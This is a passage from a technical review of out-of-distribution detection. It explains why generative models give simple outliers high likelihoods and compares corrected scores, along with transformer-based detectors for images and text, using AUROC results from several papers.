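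DINOv2 is another exception. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 images, enlarged to the size it needs, was almost unrelated to those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.02. On larger ImageNet photographs of eagles, its ranking agreed moderately with those of I-JEPA and the diffusion model, and simpler photographs again scored higher. Lu and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the enlargement combined with DINOv2's own tendencies. The enlargement alone cannot explain it, since I-JEPA and the diffusion model also scored enlarged images and gave the simple ones higher scores.

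In Glow, the volume term almost entirely determines how CIFAR-10 images rank by likelihood. Its correlation with the full likelihood was 0.9975, compared with 0.588 for the latent term. This agrees with what Nalisnick and colleagues saw between data sets, although constant-volume flows also favour simple images.

Ranking simple photographs above complex ones within CIFAR-10 may be correct. A simple photograph may be more probable than any particular complex one, because there are far more ways to be complex. If so, the models' mistake is to extend a reasonable rule about familiar photographs to house numbers, which are outside the distribution. The rule probably doesn't come from an accurate estimate of how common simple photographs are, since the training data in the one-image experiment contained none.

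### High density in thin regions

These findings still have to fit with the fact that the models never generate the simple outliers. Kamkari and colleagues explain this with the number of directions in which each kind of image can vary. They illustrate it with a model in three dimensions that mixes two Gaussians far apart from each other:

$$p_\theta(x)=(1-\delta)\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_{\text{in}},\Sigma_{\text{in}})+\delta\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_{\text{out}},\Sigma_{\text{out}}),$$

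$$\Sigma_{\text{in}}=\mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2,\sigma^2,\varepsilon^2),\qquad \Sigma_{\text{out}}=\mathrm{diag}(\varepsilon^2,\sigma^2,\varepsilon^2).$$

Because the width $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\sigma$, the familiar part is shaped like a sheet, wide in two directions, and the outlier part like a thread, wide in only one. Their local intrinsic dimensions are therefore 2 and 1.

The density at the peak of a Gaussian is inversely proportional to the product of its widths. The ratio of the two peaks is therefore

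$$\frac{p_\theta(\mu_{\text{out}})}{p_\theta(\mu_{\text{in}})}\approx\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=0.01$, the model generates an outlier only once in a hundred draws, yet the outlier peak is about ten times as dense as the familiar one. As in the finite example of misestimation, a small probability produces high likelihoods when it is concentrated on a small region.

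Images have thousands of dimensions, and each additional direction in which the outliers are thin and the familiar data are wide contributes another factor of $\sigma/\varepsilon$. With the same widths and a hundred such directions, the factor is $10^{300}$, so the outliers could have higher density than the familiar data even if the model had no realistic chance of generating an outlier.

This also explains why the inversion goes only one way. If the outliers were wide in more directions than the familiar data, a high density throughout their region would give them a large share of the probability, and the model would generate them.

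Kamkari and colleagues used this account to build a detector that accepts an image as familiar only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the singular values above a small cutoff in the Jacobian of the map from latent vectors to images. Each of these values corresponds to a direction in which changing the latent vector noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they add noise to the image several times and examine the network's corrections. These should point back towards the region of high density, so the image can vary in the directions they don't span. For both kinds of model, they choose the cutoff using only the training data.

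| Trained on | Outliers | Flow: likelihood alone | Flow: with dimension | Diffusion: likelihood alone | Diffusion: with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

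The gains are largest on simple outliers with a high likelihood, as the account predicts. Adding the dimension helps little when the outliers are about as complex as the familiar images. For the flow, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.521 to 0.562, and it stayed at 0.49 when the datasets were swapped.

Kamkari and colleagues compute the AUROC in a way that somewhat overstates the detector's performance. The detector has two thresholds, so many settings give the same false-alarm rate, and for each rate they plot the setting that catches the most test outliers. A user who did not know the outliers could not choose that setting. One of the available settings ignores the dimension, so the combined score can never do worse than the likelihood alone. The dimension estimate is also sensitive to how its cutoff is chosen. With either of two fixed cutoffs, the flow's AUROC on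 CIFAR-10 against SVHN was about 0.73 instead of 0.936.

A test that replaced real photographs with images generated by the model gives stronger support. The generated images follow the model's distribution by construction, so a mismatch between the model and the photographs cannot affect the comparison. When separating images generated by the CIFAR-10 flow from SVHN images, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.014, and adding the dimension raised it to 0.950. For the diffusion model, the AUROC rose from 0.000 to 0.987. The models have regions of high density and low dimension that they never sample from, and SVHN's images of house numbers lie in these regions.

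The geometry shows that such regions can exist, but not why they should contain house numbers rather than some other low-dimensional set of images. For flows, Kamkari et al. point to the local correlations found by Kirichenko et al. and Schirrmeister et al. They consider the question open for diffusion models, but cite Goodier and Campbell's suggestion that the denoising network prioritises fine detail when there is little noise, and simple outliers share such detail with photographs. That would not explain why a diffusion model's own samples receive such low likelihoods.

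## Scores that correct the likelihood, and how well they hold up

Several other fixes, like the intrinsic-dimension detector, keep the trained model and change only the score. Each relies on an assumption about how outliers differ from familiar inputs, and tends to fail where that assumption is wrong. In the formulas below, a higher score always means a less familiar input, so some signs differ from those in the original papers.

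### Subtracting a background likelihood

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a recurrent network on DNA sequences from known bacteria. Its likelihood barely separated sequences of known bacteria from those of unknown bacteria, with an AUROC of 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of a sequence's letters that are G or C. A sequence from an unknown bacterium could therefore get a high likelihood from its overall composition, without containing any of the patterns typical of known bacteria.

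Their remedy treats every input as a combination of two parts. The background $x_B$ follows general statistics, such as GC-content in DNA, and the semantic part $x_S$ contains the patterns specific to the familiar data. If the two are independent, $p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. It is seldom clear which pixels or letters belong to which part, so Ren and colleagues train a second model, $p_b$, on copies of the training data in which they have replaced some values at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. This destroys the specific patterns but leaves the general statistics mostly intact. The score is

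$$S_{\text{ratio}}(x)=\log p_b(x)-\log p_\theta(x).$$

If both models assign the background the same likelihood, its contribution cancels and only the semantic part affects the score. The method assumes that outliers differ from familiar inputs in the semantic part, and that the added noise removes only that part.

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports that, with PixelCNN++ as the generative model, Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.997 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.912 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues needed some outliers to choose the amount of noise, though not the ones in the test. For the CIFAR-10 model, they used greyscale CIFAR-10 images.

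In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), one reviewer doubted that real inputs divide so neatly into background and object, and gave the example of a background effect that darkens an image. Such an effect changes every pixel, including those of the object. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, adds the practical objection that the user has to work out the data's background statistics and train a model of them.

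*Resultant* (2024) works out when the ratio helps. Compared with the plain likelihood, it changes the average advantage of familiar inputs $P$ over outliers $Q$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_b(x)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_b(x)].$$

This is positive only if the background model also rates the outliers as more likely than the in-distribution data. The correction therefore improves detection when the outliers have simpler backgrounds and worsens it when their backgrounds are more complex.

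Later measurements fit this analysis. Kim and Yoon re-tested a likelihood ratio on ResFlow and obtained 0.851 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. This is somewhat below the original 0.912, and the change of generative model is a likely reason. The ratio did much worse on other pairs. With CelebA as the familiar data, it reached only 0.446 on SVHN. With MNIST as the familiar data and FashionMNIST as the outliers, it scored 0.087, while the plain likelihood scored 0.979. Images of clothes are more complex than images of digits, so a background model probably also assigns them a lower likelihood, and subtracting its score removes the difference that made the plain likelihood work.

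### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

Serrà and colleagues use an ordinary image compressor in place of a trained background model. They had found that an image's compressed file size closely predicts its likelihood, with a correlation of −0.90 or stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10. File size alone also detected outliers about as badly as Glow's likelihood did, with an AUROC of 0.077 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.083 for Glow.

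Let $L(x)$ be the compressed size in bits, divided by the number of pixel values $D$. The corrected score is

$$S_{\text{comp}}(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p_\theta(x)}{D}-L(x).$$

The first term is the model's bits per dimension, so the score compares the model, as a compressor specialised in the in-distribution data, with a general-purpose image compressor.

Suppose the general compressor needs 9,216 bits for a house-number image with 3,072 pixel values, or 3 bits per value, and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needs 7,680 bits, or 2.5 per value. The image's score is $2.5-3=-0.5$. If a typical CIFAR-10 photograph takes 5 bits per value with the general compressor and 3.5 with Glow, its score is $3.5-5=-1.5$. The house number looks more familiar than the photograph by plain likelihood, because 2.5 is less than 3.5, but less familiar by the corrected score, because Glow saves only 0.5 bits per value on it,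 compared with 1.5 on the photograph.

Serrà and colleagues mention zero as one possible threshold, since a positive score means that the general compressor describes the image better than the model does. With that threshold, the house number in this example would pass as familiar. The score ranks the images correctly, but a user would still have to set the threshold from familiar data.

The built-in assumption is that a model's advantage over a general compressor is largest on the kind of image it has learned. How well this works depends a good deal on the compressor. These are the AUROCs that Serrà and colleagues report for Glow:

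| Compressor | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 0.841 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| JPEG2000 | 0.493 | 0.974 | 0.701 |
| FLIF | 0.997 | 0.950 | 0.863 |

They call the score parameter-free, but the user still has to choose a compressor, and none is best in all three columns. JPEG2000's result on SVHN doesn't show how well it would do on MNIST.

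The choice of compressor also explains an apparent failure to replicate. Serrà and colleagues' headline figure for SVHN is 0.950, while *The Signal in the Noise* reports 0.782 for the same correction. The later test used PNG, a weaker compressor, and its result is close to the 0.787 that Serrà and colleagues had found with PNG. (Two other tables in their paper give 0.950 for PNG, apparently because someone mislabelled the FLIF results.)

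Results with other training data are harder to reconcile. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk trained a continuous flow on CelebA, and the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.179 to 0.077 on SVHN and from 0.728 to 0.224 on CIFAR-10. Kim and Yoon got 0.800 for CelebA against SVHN with ResFlow, and the difference between the flows may explain the gap. In Kim and Yoon's tests, the correction failed on MNIST against FashionMNIST, where it lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.341. As with the likelihood ratio, the outliers in that pair are the more complex images.

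### Distance from the usual likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues turned their conjecture about typical sets into a practical test for likelihoods that are unusually low or unusually high. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the score in their 2019 paper is

$$S_{\text{typ}}(x_1,\dots,x_M)=\left|-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_\theta(x_m)-\hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, they drew many random batches of held-out familiar inputs and chose the value that only 1% of them exceeded. The assumption is that familiar inputs have similar likelihoods and outliers have different ones.

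With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image SVHN batches, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. Larger batches help because averaging cancels the variation between individual images. But this helps only if outliers arrive together, since one outlier among normal inputs would hardly move the average.

When the two likelihood distributions coincided, as with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the test flagged only about 20% of batches, even with 150 images per batch. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of unseen faces was, so no threshold on this score could have reliably separated CIFAR-10 from unseen faces.

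This method flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches at its fixed threshold. The comparison by Serrà and colleagues mistakenly lists that figure as an AUROC of 0.420, which would be worse than guessing. AUROCs for single images on this pair are much higher. Serrà and colleagues measured 0.845 with a similar two-sided score on Glow, *The Signal in the Noise* reports 0.790, and Kim and Yoon report 0.887.

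On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the score did worse than chance in the last two papers, at 0.421 and 0.363. This is because the likelihoods of faces cluster near the CIFAR-10 average, while those of CIFAR-10 photographs spread widely around it. In *The Signal in the Noise*, the images this score rated least familiar were mostly CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

Density-of-states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2021, extends the idea to several statistics at once. For flows these are the log-likelihood, the log-probability of the latent vector and the volume term. For each statistic $T_j$, the method estimates from the training data how common each value is, as a smooth one-dimensional density $\hat q_j$, and adds up the results:

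$$S_{\text{DoSE}}(x)=-\sum_{j}\log \hat q_j\big(T_j(x)\big).$$

The method flags an input if its statistics have values that are rare among familiar inputs, whether high or low. This can catch an outlier whose latent term and volume term are both unusual but cancel when added. In the re-test by Bomatter and colleagues, the method had an AUROC of 0.802 on SVHN and 0.432 on CelebA, both barely higher than scoring by distance from the average likelihood. The gain was larger on photographs with artificial damage such as blur or fog. Across 19 kinds of damage, the method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for that distance and 0.59 for the plain likelihood.

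### A result that other groups could not reproduce

Choi and colleagues trained five copies of a model from different random starting points and measured how much they disagree. Their score is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which with the sign reversed is

$$S_{\text{WAIC}}(x)=\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

where the variance and the mean run over the five models. Here the assumption is that training determines the likelihood of familiar inputs and leaves that of outliers partly to chance, so that the models agree on the former and disagree on the latter.

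With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC from 0.075 to 1.000 on SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.997 on CelebA, but left it at 0.50 for CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down. Choi and colleagues presented the success as a puzzle, because their experiment with ensembles of Gaussians implied that WAIC should not detect SVHN at all. In that experiment, WAIC, like the likelihood, rated the point at the centre as the most familiar, although samples almost never fall there.

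Two groups then failed to reproduce the result. Nalisnick and colleagues computed WAIC with five of their own Glows in 2019, and the SVHN images looked at least as familiar as the CIFAR-10 photographs. They knew of two differences from the original set-up, the optimisation algorithm and the stopping rule for training, but neither changed the outcome. Bomatter and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.332 with five continuous flows. The distributions of variance across their models overlapped heavily for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the difference in variance that the score relies on was missing.

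Bomatter and colleagues suspect that flow matching gives much more stable likelihoods than Glow does. That may explain their own result, but not that of Nalisnick and colleagues, who used Glow. The units could also matter, because measuring log-likelihood per pixel value divides the mean by 3,072 and the variance by the square of that, which nearly eliminates the correction. Changing the units would not make the score work for the continuous flows, though, because their variances overlap in any unit. The original result may depend on some detail of how Choi and colleagues trained their Glows. Until someone identifies it, the figure of 1.000 is poor evidence that disagreement between models reveals outliers.

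The table collects the results for models trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the AUROC on SVHN and then on CelebA.

| Score | Original paper | Re-test on a continuous flow (*The Signal in the Noise*) | Re-test on ResFlow (Kim and Yoon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | – | 0.105, 0.496 | 0.026, 0.635 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.912, – | – | 0.851, 0.702 |
| Complexity correction | 0.950, 0.863 | 0.782, 0.615 | 0.794, 0.625 |
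| Distance from average | batches only | 0.790, 0.421 | 0.887, 0.363 |
| WAIC | 1.000, 0.997 | 0.332, 0.450 | – |
| Density of states | – | 0.802, 0.432 | – |

Every correction except WAIC fixes most of the likelihood's failure on SVHN. On CelebA, the plain likelihood is a weak detector, but it does not usually score out-of-distribution images above in-distribution ones. There, the corrections improved detection modestly at best in the re-tests.

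### Newer scores and what they measure

Some recent methods measure how a diffusion model handles an image instead of how likely it rates it. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add noise to an image at many strengths and let the model remove it. At each strength $\sigma$ they compare the noisy image $x_\sigma$ with the denoised one $D_\sigma(x_\sigma)$ by several measures $d^{(m)}$, among them pixel error, perceptual similarity and texture:

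$$\phi_\sigma^{(m)}(x)=d^{(m)}\big(x_\sigma,D_\sigma(x_\sigma)\big).$$

These numbers form a vector for each image. A standard anomaly detector is fitted to the vectors of familiar images and computes the score. The method treats an image as an outlier if the model denoises it in an unusual way.

The average AUROC was 0.826 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and 0.740 with ImageNet. The outliers for CIFAR-10 included mirrored and partly blackened CIFAR-10 images, butterflies and MNIST digits, so the 0.826 average is not comparable with the figures for SVHN or CelebA. On the same outliers, pixel error alone reached 0.753 and the Mahalanobis distance in an ordinary classifier reached 0.842.

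Jaziri and colleagues are more interested in distinguishing kinds of outlier, which a single number does badly. On ImageNet, a small network trained on labelled examples identified the kind of outlier from their vectors with 62% accuracy, compared with 34% from the combined outputs of the standard detectors. On CIFAR-10, the two were almost equal, at 71%.

Kim and Yoon built a detector on the entropy account of the failure. They add noise to every test image before the flow scores it, and add more to images that look unfamiliar:

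$$S(x)=-\log p_\theta(x+\epsilon),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\ ((1-\lambda)\alpha)^2 I\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall strength of the noise, and $\lambda$ is the image's greatest similarity to any training image. Similarity is measured between the two images' representations from a ResNet-152, a convolutional classifier pre-trained on ImageNet. With ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC is 0.992 on SVHN and 0.983 on CelebA, far above every re-tested score in the table.

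The flow contributes little to these results. Similarity alone, with no generative model, reaches AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.989. When Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the image, the AUROCs were still 0.994 and 0.988. In that case, the flow's score only reflects how much noise was added, which the ResNet-based similarity determines. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and do not claim to beat similarity alone. They consider the comparison with the same flow's plain likelihood to be the proper test of their entropy account.

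In another test, the flow does contribute. The real similarities were replaced with random numbers that separated the two data sets only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. For a flow trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, the combined score reached 0.816. But the plain likelihood scores 0.997 on that pair, so the noise lowered the score far more than the similarity raised it.

*The Signal in the Noise* returns to the latent vector. A perfect flow would turn familiar images into Gaussian noise, and an old test of this is whether the vector's length is close to $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$. Choi and colleagues had tried this test on Glow and got AUROCs of 0.744 on SVHN and 0.229 on CelebA. They also found that Glow maps CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images to vectors that are too short on average, with mean lengths between 42 and 54. The test is also crude, because a vector of the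 right length can still contain an obvious pattern.

Bomatter and colleagues therefore treat the 3,072 latent values of one image as 3,072 separate draws and test two properties. The Anderson–Darling statistic, $S_{\text{AD}}$, measures how far the distribution of the values departs from a standard Gaussian. The second statistic looks for repeating patterns. It uses the power spectrum, which gives the strength of the vector's variation at each frequency, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean:

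$$S_{\text{CV}}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{PSD}}}{\mu_{\text{PSD}}}.$$

For pure Gaussian noise the expected value is 1, and regular patterns push it higher. To combine the two, they convert each statistic to its rank among held-out familiar images, from 0 to 1, and take the larger rank:

$$S(x)=\max\big(\hat F_{\text{AD}}(S_{\text{AD}}),\ \hat F_{\text{CV}}(S_{\text{CV}})\big).$$

The score does not use the likelihood. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC is 0.946 on SVHN and 0.671 on CelebA. With a flow trained on CelebA, it is 0.986 on SVHN and 0.910 on CIFAR-10. The complexity correction did worse than chance on both of these CelebA-trained pairs. The method needs no outliers for tuning, and held-out familiar images are enough to set the false-alarm rate.

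The flow leaves large patches of constant colour visible in the latent vector, even for CIFAR-10 photographs, so the Anderson–Darling statistic wrongly flags familiar images that contain them. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is the cause.

### A better definition, or compensation for an error

A corrected score that detects images of house numbers may measure what makes an input unfamiliar, or it may only cancel a known error in the models. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed typicality as a better definition of unfamiliarity, while Zhang and colleagues attributed the success of typicality tests to errors in the models.

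*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) suggests another reading, in which several corrections amount to the Neyman–Pearson ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ with a stand-in for the unknown outlier density $q$. In the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, the stand-in is the model of noisy images. In the complexity correction, it is a distribution proportional to $2^{-D\,L(x)}$, which assigns higher probability to images that compress better. Serrà and colleagues also derive their score as a ratio, but they treat the compressor as a model of all possible images. Treating it as a model of outliers amounts to assuming that outliers will be simple.

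This reading explains the failures on complex outliers, where the assumption that outliers are simple is wrong. The view that the corrections only offset the models' tendency to assign higher likelihoods to simple images also explains them, because that tendency helps detect complex outliers and removing it makes detection worse. The results on SVHN don't distinguish the two views either, since the corrections should succeed there under both.

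One result from the 2019 experiments counts against typicality as a definition. If the test were meant to measure membership in the model's typical set, $\hat H$ should be the average over images that the model generates. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this with a Glow trained on FashionMNIST, using NotMNIST, a set of letters, as outliers. The test flagged none of the 25-image batches, whereas it flagged all of them when $\hat H$ was the average over training images. They attribute the failure to the wider spread of likelihoods among generated images and expect better models to close the gap. The version that works tests whether an input's likelihood resembles those of the training data, which is a weaker criterion than membership in the typical set.

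Compensation cannot be the full explanation, however. In the experiment by Kamkari and colleagues with generated images, the model assigned house numbers higher likelihoods than its own samples, so the likelihood needed correcting even when the model's distribution defined what was familiar. The latent test fits that finding best because it in effect checks whether the flow could plausibly have generated the image. It is also the only score here that stayed well above chance on all six pairs of CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA without a pre-trained classifier. No score can detect every possible outlier, and 0.671 on faces is still a weak result, but a test that works for outliers both simpler and more complex than the training data has a better claim to define an outlier than a correction that works in only one direction.

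## Tests of pre-trained transformers on text

Some of the first clear evidence that pre-trained transformers detect outliers well came from text. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to separate positive film reviews from negative ones, then gave them text from other sources and recorded their confidence, using the maximum softmax probability as the only score. None of the classifiers saw outliers during training.

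### Film-review classifiers on other kinds of text

The training set, SST-2, consists of short passages from professional film reviews. The outliers came from five other collections: newsgroup posts on subjects such as motorcycles and space (20 Newsgroups), image captions (Multi30K), English sentences from a translation data set (WMT16), and sentence pairs from two tests of logical inference (RTE and SNLI). The table shows percentages averaged over the five collections. Random guessing would give a FAR95 of 95%.

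| Classifier | Accuracy on SST-2 | Mean FAR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| Average of word2vec vectors | 81.4 | 86.2 | 51.8 |
| Average of GloVe vectors | 80.3 | 76.9 | 64.5 |
| LSTM on word2vec | 87.5 | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| LSTM on GloVe | 87.4 | 85.4 | 60.4 |
| ConvNet on word2vec | 85.3 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| ConvNet on GloVe | 84.8 | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | – | 42.5 | 83.1 |
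| BERT Base | 91.9 | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 93.6 | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 43.0 | 88.7 |

A bag-of-words model counts words and ignores their order. Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector. The classifier then averages these vectors or passes them to a recurrent network (LSTM) or a convolutional one (ConvNet). DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, and RoBERTa is a variant of BERT trained on more text.

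Every transformer detected outliers much better than every other model. Some of the other models did worse than guessing on certain types of outliers. For example, the bag-of-words model had an AUROC of only 17% on newsgroup posts, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier can therefore be more confident on outliers than on in-distribution examples, just as a generative model can assign outliers a higher likelihood.

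The seven weaker systems were all classifiers, not generative models. Their networks had no pre-training, although six used word vectors learned beforehand. The study shows that pre-trained transformers detect outliers better than other classifiers do, but it doesn't compare them directly with detection by likelihood. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that being a language model cannot fully explain BERT's success, because language models detected outliers poorly in the 2018 experiments on outlier exposure. This comparison is loose, since those experiments used different networks, outliers and scores.

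RoBERTa has the highest mean AUROC, 0.3 points above BERT Large, but its mean FAR95 is 12.5 points worse. This can happen because AUROC counts all pairs of an outlier and a familiar input equally, while FAR95 depends on the outliers that are hardest to catch. For example, if a detector scores 90% of outliers above every familiar input but cannot distinguish the other 10% from familiar inputs, its AUROC is $0.90+0.10\times0.5=0.95$. To catch 95% of the outliers, it must catch half of the difficult ones, and it then also flags half of the familiar inputs, so its FAR95 is 50%. If the scores of outliers and familiar inputs instead formed two bell curves of equal width, with the same AUROC, the FAR95 would be only about 25%.

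RoBERTa does poorly mainly on two of the five collections. Its FAR95 is 61% on image captions and 65% on the translation sentences, against 23% and 44% for BERT Large, although the AUROCs differ by only two points on each. RoBERTa evidently assigns very high confidence to its sentiment predictions for a minority of these sentences. BERT Large would have been the better choice for catching nearly all outliers.

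### What pre-training might contribute

Hendrycks and colleagues call it flawed to explain the transformers' advantage by their being better classifiers, noting that higher accuracy had not reliably improved detection on images. Their own results support this, since the LSTM on word2vec is the most accurate of the models without pre-training but also the worst detector among them.

The amount of training text alone does not explain why pre-trained transformers detect outliers better either. BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and GloVe from about 840 billion, yet classifiers built on GloVe detect outliers far less well. GloVe keeps only one vector per word, though, so more text may still help a network that can retain more of it.

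They consider the diversity of the text a partial explanation, because varied training data had improved detection in image models. The earlier work on outlier exposure gives this some support. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a small recurrent classifier from scratch on film reviews, and its confidence detected outliers with a mean AUROC of 61.6%. After further training to be unsure about sentences from Wikipedia, it reached 89.3%, roughly BERT's level, though it was tested on a different selection of outliers. Some exposure to other kinds of text evidently helps a great deal. But RoBERTa, which had larger and more varied pre-training data, barely improved on BERT's AUROC and had a worse FAR95.

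The last possible explanation is self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled data, for example by filling in hidden words. Image models trained this way had also been much better at detection. All the transformers in the study had such training, so its effect cannot be separated from those of the other possible explanations. The study also did not test a transformer without pre-training, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the architecture.

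### Confidence and likelihood from similar transformers

A language model such as GPT-2 is both a pre-trained transformer and an autoregressive generative model, so it assigns a likelihood to any text. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) compared likelihood with confidence as scores for detecting out-of-distribution text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the in-distribution texts and scored inputs by average log-likelihood per token. They also fine-tuned a RoBERTa model of about the same size on the same data and scored inputs by its confidence.

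They expected the better score to depend on how the outliers differ from the familiar texts. As Ren and colleagues did for their likelihood ratio, they split a text $x$ into a semantic part $s$ and an independent background $b$, such as genre or style. If only $s$ carries information about the label $y$, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(b)\,p(s\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(b)\,p(s)}=\frac{p(s\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(s)}.$$

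The background cancels out, so changing it cannot affect an ideal classifier's confidence. The likelihood depends on both the background and the meaning, so irrelevant variation in the background can hide a change in meaning.

The results mostly fit. These are some of the AUROCs, in percent:

| Familiar texts | Outliers | GPT-2 likelihood | RoBERTa confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News in five categories | News in other categories | 60.2 | 78.9 |
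| Wikipedia text in four categories | Wikipedia text in other categories | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | 97.9 | 66.2 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Pairs built on antonyms | 4.5 | 55.3 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Pairs with a repeated phrase | 19.6 | 51.6 |

Confidence was the better detector on both pairs with new categories, and likelihood was better on 11 of the 12 pairs with the same task but a different source. RoBERTa almost failed to flag Yelp reviews as out-of-distribution, but this may not be a fault, since it classified their sentiment with 94.4% accuracy, slightly better than on SST-2. Whether a detector should flag inputs that the classifier handles well depends on what the detector is used for.

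The results in the last two rows resemble the failures on simple images. MNLI is a test of logical inference, and the antonym pairs consist of two almost identical sentences, so GPT-2 can predict most of the second from the first. In the other set, the phrase "and true is true" appears five times in a row. Both kinds of text are easy to predict from what comes just before, as smooth images are easy to predict from neighbouring pixels. The likelihood was well below chance as a detector on both sets, even though GPT-2 had been pre-trained on a large amount of text.

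### Dividing one language model's likelihood by another's

Averaging per token matters in that comparison. Each additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1, so the total likelihood falls as a text gets longer, whatever it is about. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on IMDB's full-length reviews and tested it on SST-2 reviews, which are only one or two sentences long. They found an AUROC near 0 for the total likelihood and 96.9% for the average per token.

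Larger models have the same problem. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024; presented at AISTATS 2025) used newsgroup posts as the familiar data. The total likelihood from Llama-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, detected SST-2 film reviews with an AUROC of 0.008. The paper's notation suggests that this is the likelihood before fine-tuning, but the GPT-2 result shows that fine-tuning does not remove the effect of length.

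Their correction needs only two models that many developers already have, the base model $p_{\text{base}}$ and a copy $p_{\text{ft}}$ that they have fine-tuned on the familiar texts:

$$S(x)=\log p_{\text{base}}(x)-\log p_{\text{ft}}(x).$$

The score is low if fine-tuning made the text easier to predict and high if it did not. The base model stands in for the unknown outlier distribution in the Neyman–Pearson ratio. This assumes that outliers will be ordinary language.

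Suppose a newsgroup post of 300 tokens takes 900 bits to encode under the base model and 810 under the fine-tuned one, while a film review of 20 tokens takes 100 bits and 102 bits. By the fine-tuned model's likelihood alone, the review looks far more familiar, because 102 is less than 810. The ratio gives the post a score of −90 and the review a score of +2, which correctly ranks the post as more familiar. Length still affects the score, because a short familiar text has few tokens on which fine-tuning could have helped, so its score stays close to zero.

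Here are the AUROCs for Llama-7B. In the first three rows, the outliers come from a different source than the in-distribution texts. In the other rows, both sets are requests to automated assistants, and the outliers are kinds of request absent from the training data.

| Familiar texts | Outliers | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0.063 | 1.000 |
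| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD | Other requests | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| SNIPS | Other requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 | Other requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |

The first two rows exaggerate the benefit, because averaging per token would probably have corrected much of the error caused by length. The near-OOD rows are better evidence that the ratio itself helps. On CLINC150, though, a detector that uses class labels and the Mahalanobis distance in a transformer's representations reached 0.982. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels are especially informative there because the data set has 150 classes.

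Ren and colleagues had already used a background model in 2019. In 2022, Jin and colleagues tried the ratio with GPT-2 and found it inferior to their own method, which trains the representations by contrasting texts with one another. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ratio's better results to larger models, and with Llama-7B it beat Jin and colleagues' method on all three sets of requests.

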